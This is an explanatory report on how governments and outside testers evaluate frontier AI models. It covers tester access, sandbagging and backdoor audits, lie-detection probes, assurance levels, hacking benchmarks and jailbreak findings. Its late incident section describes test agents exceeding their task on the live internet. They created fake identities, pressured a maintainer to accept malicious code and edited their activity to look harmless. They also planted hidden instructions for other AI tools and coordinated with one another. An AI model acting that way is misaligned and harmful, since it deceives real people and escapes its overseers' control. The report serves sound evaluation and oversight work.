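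Politics may partly explain the government's treatment of Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against the company, though Sacks denied that its earlier dispute with the Pentagon played any part. Officials also restricted OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, so they probably did not invent their fear of powerful hacking models to punish Anthropic. But they might have given OpenAI more than the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic.

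### Will developers share less?

The Fable case gives companies a reason to keep quiet about flaws in AI models. Anthropic had let the government test its model before release, but this did not protect it from the order. Amazon reported a flaw and within two days could no longer use the model, while Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, faced a crisis. Some Amazon engineers joked that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy organization, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

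So far, the companies' visible behavior does not support this. When Fable returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for the tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks they found in Fable. OpenAI took part in the government's review of GPT-6 Astra in September. Over the summer, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google DeepMind endorsed outside testing.

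But the companies had little freedom to refuse. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could have prevented the sale. Kessler made the threat explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer in that position will hand over its model, because a refusal is easy to see and damaging to the developer.

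When a company doesn't tell the government about a flaw, nobody outside the company knows. A developer can cooperate with every scheduled test and still decide that an ambiguous finding isn't worth reporting. Whether this has happened can't be determined from public evidence. Outsiders like Amazon are probably the most tempted to stay silent, because they can tell the developer privately and leave the government out. Amazon did, however, later help draft the severity scale.

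The government could reduce this temptation and still keep its power to withdraw a model. It could promise developers a fixed period to repair a reported flaw, and reserve immediate shutdowns for cases where attackers are already causing serious harm or a repair has failed. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to satisfy officials in June, and on the public evidence it could have done the same work with Fable still running.

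## What access testers need to find flaws

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a narrow jailbreak of Fable could grow into a serious one. A tester who can only type prompts is unlikely to settle such a question. Testers' findings depend on how much of a model they can see and change, and on their time, staff and computing power. Developers control most of these conditions, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model may face legal threats.

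### Testing from the outside

Anyone with a customer account can test a model through its public interface. If the model writes working attack code, the tester has shown that the flaw exists in the product people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The developer reveals little beyond what paying customers can already see.

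Finding no flaws through the public interface is weak evidence that a model has none, because safeguards may hide what the model can do and request limits may keep testers from repeating a test often enough to trust the result. Rare failures are also easy to miss. For example, an engineer could secretly train a model to add a security hole to any code it writes when the prompt contains a certain phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly miss this backdoor.

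Some developers also let testers read a model's reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. This can help testers tell whether a model is unable to do a task or refusing to, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Testers can learn more from a language model's output probabilities than from its answers alone. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word before picking one. If a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only the answers needs tens of thousands of attempts to measure that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can find it almost immediately. The probabilities don't help with prompts that nobody has tried. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a tester can use them to work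 out the model's size and parts of its architecture.

A version of the model with reduced safeguards shows what an attacker could get from it after bypassing them. If testers can also switch individual filters on and off, they can see which one stopped a request. They may still underestimate the model's abilities, because some appear only after further training or with better tools. The main risk of this access is that a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could get help with hacking that the safeguards would normally block.

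### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Developers often suppress harmful abilities without removing them. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Testers who can fine-tune a model can therefore find abilities that no prompt brought out. They especially need this access when customers can fine-tune the model too.

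Fine-tuning may also be the best defense against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic held a contest to see whether testers could detect it (Taylor, Black et al., *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers.

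A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked genuine.

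The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly. Such training is still useful to a government, because officials who want to know how well a model can hack need to see its full performance and don't have to prove that it was underperforming before. But Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that start sandbagging for other reasons.

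Testers who fine-tune a model gain dangerous knowledge, such as which examples break its safety training. The developer has to rely on the testers to keep that knowledge secure.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. Testers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognize activation patterns that accompany behavior such as lying. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the red team's distractions also set them off on harmless models. A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect, and other things may set it off. Giving outsiders access to activations also makes it easier for them to reconstruct parts of the model.

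Testers who have a model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and search automatically for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. White-box methods can also often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), though the size of frontier models makes a comprehensive audit expensive.

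Testers with this access can also alter the weights or activations directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some of these attacks correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks set aside for comparison. Tampering may therefore give some warning of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Both sides in the dispute over Fable lacked this kind of evidence.

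Giving testers the weights exposes the developer's most valuable secret. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried full white-box access on a closed model. Even with the weights, researchers can't yet translate most of a large model's calculations into a reliable account of what it will do.

More access also doesn't guarantee better results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent with only black-box access. It used a second AI model to write many different pieces of text for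 the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall. One meant to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

The investigating agent was part of the problem because it sometimes underused a tool or failed to separate real clues from noise. A skilled person might have done better with the same access. Still, a regulator could reasonably start by asking for more flexible black-box access, such as the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, but allowing it would expose far less than sharing the weights.

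### Training data and internal safety records

Training data shows testers what a model may have learned. If the data includes detailed research on dangerous viruses, they know to test the model's biology thoroughly. If it includes the questions from a standard test, they know that a high score on that test means little. They can also search the data for text that an attacker planted. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not.

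Testers can't tell from the training data how much of it the model absorbed, however, so they still have to test the model. Sharing the data also reveals how the developer chooses and filters it, and competitors could copy those methods.

Internal safety records show what the company already knows. A company could run a test ten times and publish only the most reassuring result, and testers could discover this from the full records. The same records may contain working jailbreaks or details about pathogens, which would be dangerous if leaked. What employees wrote in the records may also differ from what they did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they find it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are good enough.

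### Time, staff and the choice of questions

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that testers given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the EU code's minimum. If testing takes longer, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

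Testers also need enough queries and computing power to repeat their tests, and enough people to interpret the results. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team spent the equivalent of six weeks of one person's full-time work on just five models.

The right to choose the questions may matter as much as any of these. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the two sides had agreed on seven questions in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the investigators also had no direct access to relevant infrastructure data, and that the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were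 often unreliable. They could have answered all seven questions correctly and still missed a cause that the questions didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should set their own criteria and be free to widen an audit when new issues emerge.

### An experiment on trading access for data

Disputes between developers and testers usually concern access alone. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a tester with less access could make up for it with other resources. They used a probe to stand in for the tester and varied three things:

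- access, from the model's answer alone, through its output probabilities or raw score, to the activations of more and more hidden layers (the layers between input and output)
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, meaning the size of the probe

They ran the probe 64 times with each combination of resources, on three tasks.

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For example, a bank might want to know how much more often a model approves loans for one group than for another. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and had the probe estimate the gap in each. More queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced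 it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because estimating a difference between average answers mainly requires a lot of answers.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who receives a tester's query but returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task and scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

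When the probe had only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, its score stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A false "yes" looks the same as a true one. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the probe's score, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

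The access testers needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the substitute response was about as confident as the real one. When the researchers stopped matching confidence, the probe could detect the manipulation almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Users asked the models whether simple statements were true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and a separate instruction told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These were its average AUROC scores:

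| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

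The benefit of full access varied considerably by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

The probe did much worse on types of lies it had not been trained on. In one test, the models falsely denied knowing the answer to a question about weapons after users stated a harmful purpose. In another, the models deliberately chose a wrong answer. With full access and the most data, the probe's average score was 0.99 on the familiar type of lie and 0.67 on new types. On the deliberate wrong answers, it fell to about chance for two of the models. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned details specific to its training examples.

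### What a regulator could bargain for

These results suggest that a regulator should decide what it wants to find before deciding what access to demand. To check a hiring tool for bias, it could accept ordinary access and insist on thousands of queries. If it suspects a developer of faking answers, more queries won't help, and it needs access to the model's internals. To detect lies, it could accept the activations of one layer and plenty of transcripts instead of demanding the weights. The regulator would have to check that this works for each new model, because the value of access varied so much among the four models in the experiment.

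Charnock and colleagues had concluded that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for each other. Their example was a backdoor, which is very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. But they also thought that deeper access could partly make up for a short testing period. The two papers are compatible if the type of flaw determines whether one aspect of access can make up for another, and a hidden trigger phrase is much harder to find than an average difference between two groups.

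A regulator should rely more on the general pattern than on the exact scores. The small classifiers had only five input features and learned from artificial data, so they were nothing like a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but their lies came from a benchmark, and the models had been instructed to deceive when producing the lies used for training. None of the tasks involved jailbreaks or hacking, which matter most to government testers. "Compute" meant only the size of the probe, so its small effect on lie detection doesn't show how much computing power testers need to run a hacking agent for several days. A better probe might also achieve more with the same resources.

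### What behavioral tests cannot prove

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. As far as the public knew, most outside audits of leading models had used only that kind of access. Government testers now get more, but most of their evidence still comes from observing what a model does.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a clean record on behavioral tests can't prove that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective that behaves well whenever someone tests it would have the same test record as a model with no hidden objective. Testers couldn't tell the two apart from the record, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests can show that a model has a dangerous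 ability, or measure its bias.

Researchers compared the access that laws and guidelines implicitly assume with the access independent testers usually get. All seven of the laws and guidelines they studied in most detail had at least one claim where the two didn't match. They gave California's SB 53 the worst rating because it relies on claims about catastrophic risk that outsiders can't verify with the access they have.

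The logic is sound, but it proves less about existing laws than the paper's title suggests. SB 53 requires companies to assess and report their risks, which a company can do without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings partly reflect judgment, and they checked only four of their 21 rules and guidelines against the original text. The danger is that officials or the public will treat a clean report as proof of safety. In the European Union, legal access is also less of an obstacle than when the paper appeared in May, because the AI Office can now demand a model's weights.

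Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on tests that can't rule out every fault. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. Some AI models, unlike aircraft, can also distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested.

Their solution is to add evidence from inside the model. In their proposed pilot, a developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would support this claim with a probe that recognizes the relevant prompts, an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusal, and a comparison showing that the mechanism emerged during safety training. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples it had not seen. An independent tester would repeat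 the work within a fixed computing budget and publish the result even if the replication failed.

The lie-detection results show how much would depend on those examples. A probe could easily pass on new examples of a familiar kind and fail on a different kind, so the tester, not the developer, should choose the examples. False alarms would be another problem. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, such a probe would raise about ten false alarms for every deception it caught.

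Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are also still immature. They think parts of the pilot could work now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower safety claims.

### Proposed standards for access and assurance

Two proposals from January 2026 would give testers and developers standard levels to refer to, so that they need not negotiate every test from the beginning. Charnock and colleagues designed theirs around the European code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail:

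- Level 1 provides black-box access, including a version with reduced safeguards and the model's reasoning, plus basic information and at least 20 business days. It would suit a minor update.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed description of the company's own tests. It would suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor.
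- Level 3 adds full access to internals, details of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It would suit cases in which the decision to release the model depends on the results.

Charnock and colleagues believe that developers could already offer Level 2 access safely. OpenAI and Anthropic have given American and British government testers parts of this access, such as their filters' scores. But outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too short to meet even Level 1.

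Brundage and colleagues instead rate how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. A company's main product may be well protected while a riskier model that only its employees use goes unexamined, so even unlimited access to one model can give a misleading picture. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
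|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, safety records and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
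| AAL-3 | All models' internals, training data and the authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

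Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost figures are rough estimates.

With a fixed level of access, a developer knows in advance what it must provide. But testers may get internals they don't need for one question and too few queries for another. A sensible compromise would be to make Level 1 the minimum for every frontier release and let testers demand more when they can name the flaw they are looking for and explain why their current access can't reveal it. Money would still limit how many deeper audits a government could run. CAISI's entire $10 million annual budget would pay for at most ten audits at AAL-2.

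## How government tests are run and what they have found

Once testers have the access they need, they must translate a broad concern into tasks with results they can count. One such concern is that a model could help criminals break into computers. CAISI and UK AISI have described their hacking tests in enough detail for readers to follow one from start to finish.

### From a threat to a score

Testers first name a threat, for example an attacker who uses a flaw in a web browser to take over the computer it runs on. They then choose or build tasks that show how much a model could help the attacker. For this threat CAISI uses ExploitBench, a public set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs websites' code inside Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable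 copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and must write the most powerful attack it can. Because the patch shows where the flaw is, ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits known flaws, and testers need other tasks to measure whether it can find new ones.

Testers next set up a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model can run commands without reaching their other systems. CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. It also repeats some of the developer's published tests. If the scores match, a poor result on another test probably isn't due to a faulty set-up. Small choices in the set-up can affect scores. When CAISI left out a prompt that the Chinese developer Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent.

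Testers also limit how long the model can work. CAISI allows 300 messages per ExploitBench task, which makes comparisons between models fair. A real attacker can keep going, so a model that fails within the limit might still succeed for someone with more patience or money.

ExploitBench covers only one part of an attack. To test a whole attack, the American and British institutes use a cyber range, a simulated network with built-in weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists ways in which the range is easier than a real network: nobody defends it, the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure a route to the goal exists. A model that completes the attack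 could probably break into a small, badly protected company once someone gave it a way in, but it might still fail against a better-protected target such as a bank.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points per vulnerability, for results ranging from crashing the browser to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available points earned, so 50 percent doesn't mean that half the attacks succeeded. CAISI uses other AI models to grade answers to dangerous questions on whether they fully complied and how much relevant detail they contained. In biology, CAISI doesn't grade accuracy, so a model that gives detailed but wrong answers about a virus will look more dangerous than it is.

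Finally, the testers estimate how much chance could have affected the scores. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent and Mythos Preview 65.6 percent, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of almost 3 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be luck. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 40.7 percent, with standard errors of about 1 point, so Mythos Preview was clearly better at building attacks. More runs shrink the error but cost money. UK AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

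The testers report their findings to the developer, which can repair the safeguards and ask for another test. With an open-weight model, the developer can fix only the next version.

### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

CAISI tests American models with filters and other system-level safeguards turned off to measure what the models can do, and with them on to measure how well the safeguards protect the public. In both cases the models keep the refusals they learned in training, so the capability scores may understate what someone could get from a model after removing those refusals.

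Test results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of safeguard test matters. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without mentioning a crime. A government that had used only the first test would have thought the model well protected against misuse by hackers, when an attacker only had to leave out the motive.

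Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so neither result is a good guide to what an attacker could do with a downloaded copy. CAISI therefore treats its findings as a lower bound on how easy GLM-5.2 is to misuse.

### Results on leading American models

The best-documented repairs after government testing date from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. When the testers combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, about half of their attempts gave them control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons.

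Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had found universal jailbreaks in its safeguards. The company redesigned part of the system to stop that whole type of attack, not just the examples it had received. Both companies chose what to disclose, so they probably left out less flattering findings. Still, their accounts show that government testers found serious weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed or left open.

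UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of its testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* adds that the time red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. That delay will deter casual users but probably not a criminal group, which can share its method if it succeeds.

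Over the same period the models became much more capable. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025. By summer 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds in six could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Still, several commercial products can now sometimes complete an attack that takes an expert half a working week, at least when their filters are off.

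### Results on Chinese models

CAISI sends its findings on unreleased American models to their developers confidentially, so most of the detailed reports it publishes are about Chinese models. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

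In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get such a figure, CAISI borrows a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

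A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier ones. CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

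DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private so that developers could not train on the questions. But the gap depends heavily on the subject. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one mathematics test, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, so a government that cared mostly about hacking or mathematics would get a different estimate.

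Not all of CAISI's findings favor American companies. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper to use on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. About seven months earlier, CAISI had listed cost as one of DeepSeek's weaknesses.

In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 followed within weeks. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their first results on 23 July, while people could use the model only through hosted services. The hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the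 exact ExploitBench scores:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, whereas the leading American models did so on an average of 20. It did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

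In its own report, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, 3 points lower than in the joint test. The gap is more than three times the standard error, so the two set-ups probably differed. The gap doesn't change the ranking, but if a legal threshold had been set at 23 percent, the model would have scored below it in CAISI's own test and above it in the joint test.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and later published its weights, according to NIST. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI's finding of 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

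Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the finding about weak safeguards fits what the two governments saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

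UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. If that is right, a government test of a new closed model also gives some warning of what anyone will be able to download about half a year later.

### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, took a much simpler approach. In May 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got all four to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, 2026). This took them less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The GAO released its report,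 *Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 November and called the plans "viable".

The test is persuasive partly because the investigators needed no agreement with the developers and no special version of a model, and the companies could not prepare for it. Senator Maggie Hassan warned that bad actors could misuse AI in the same way, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

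It is harder to judge how much danger the chatbots add. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four, but that doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. Even with a viable plan, an attacker still has to get the materials and carry it out. The most useful measure would be "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a chatbot than with a search engine and a library. To measure it, testers could give two groups the same planning task, let only one use the chatbot, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

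The report also came out six months after the test. All four companies had updated their products by then, so the GAO's results describe the versions available last spring.

### How a British test reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet against real people and organizations during a UK AISI test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one and ran seven models on them 122 times. The unauthorized actions occurred in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

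The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents used this connection rather than breaking out of their sandbox. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full abilities.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, apparently to solve its assigned puzzle. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same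 puzzle, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less dramatic. OpenAI says the model reused a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public and used an outside service to try to get into the simulated network.

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the behavior began, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of individual people.

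The test set-up made the attacks possible but doesn't fully explain them. The institute had never told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the puzzle by the intended route. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. But the other five models had the same kind of set-up in 44 runs, and the institute recorded no unauthorized actions by any of them. Some Mythos 5 agents also took unauthorized actions even when they had all the instructions they needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions.

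These figures are a poor basis for calculating a rate of misbehavior. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included an unauthorized action, but most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left. In its own report, the institute blames its failure to reconsider internet access as models improved. That account makes a publicity stunt for the developers' products seem unlikely, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected one.

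UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. METR is due to review the incident independently. Any government that tests the most capable models with safeguards switched off gets a better measurement, but its testers then have to provide the protection themselves.

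### What a clean test record proves

Testers often want to show that a model's safeguards almost never fail. Even if the model refuses all 3,000 independent requests for dangerous help in a test, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

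If users sent a popular chatbot 10 million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the testers can't tell from this test. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, they would need 30 million trials without a failure.

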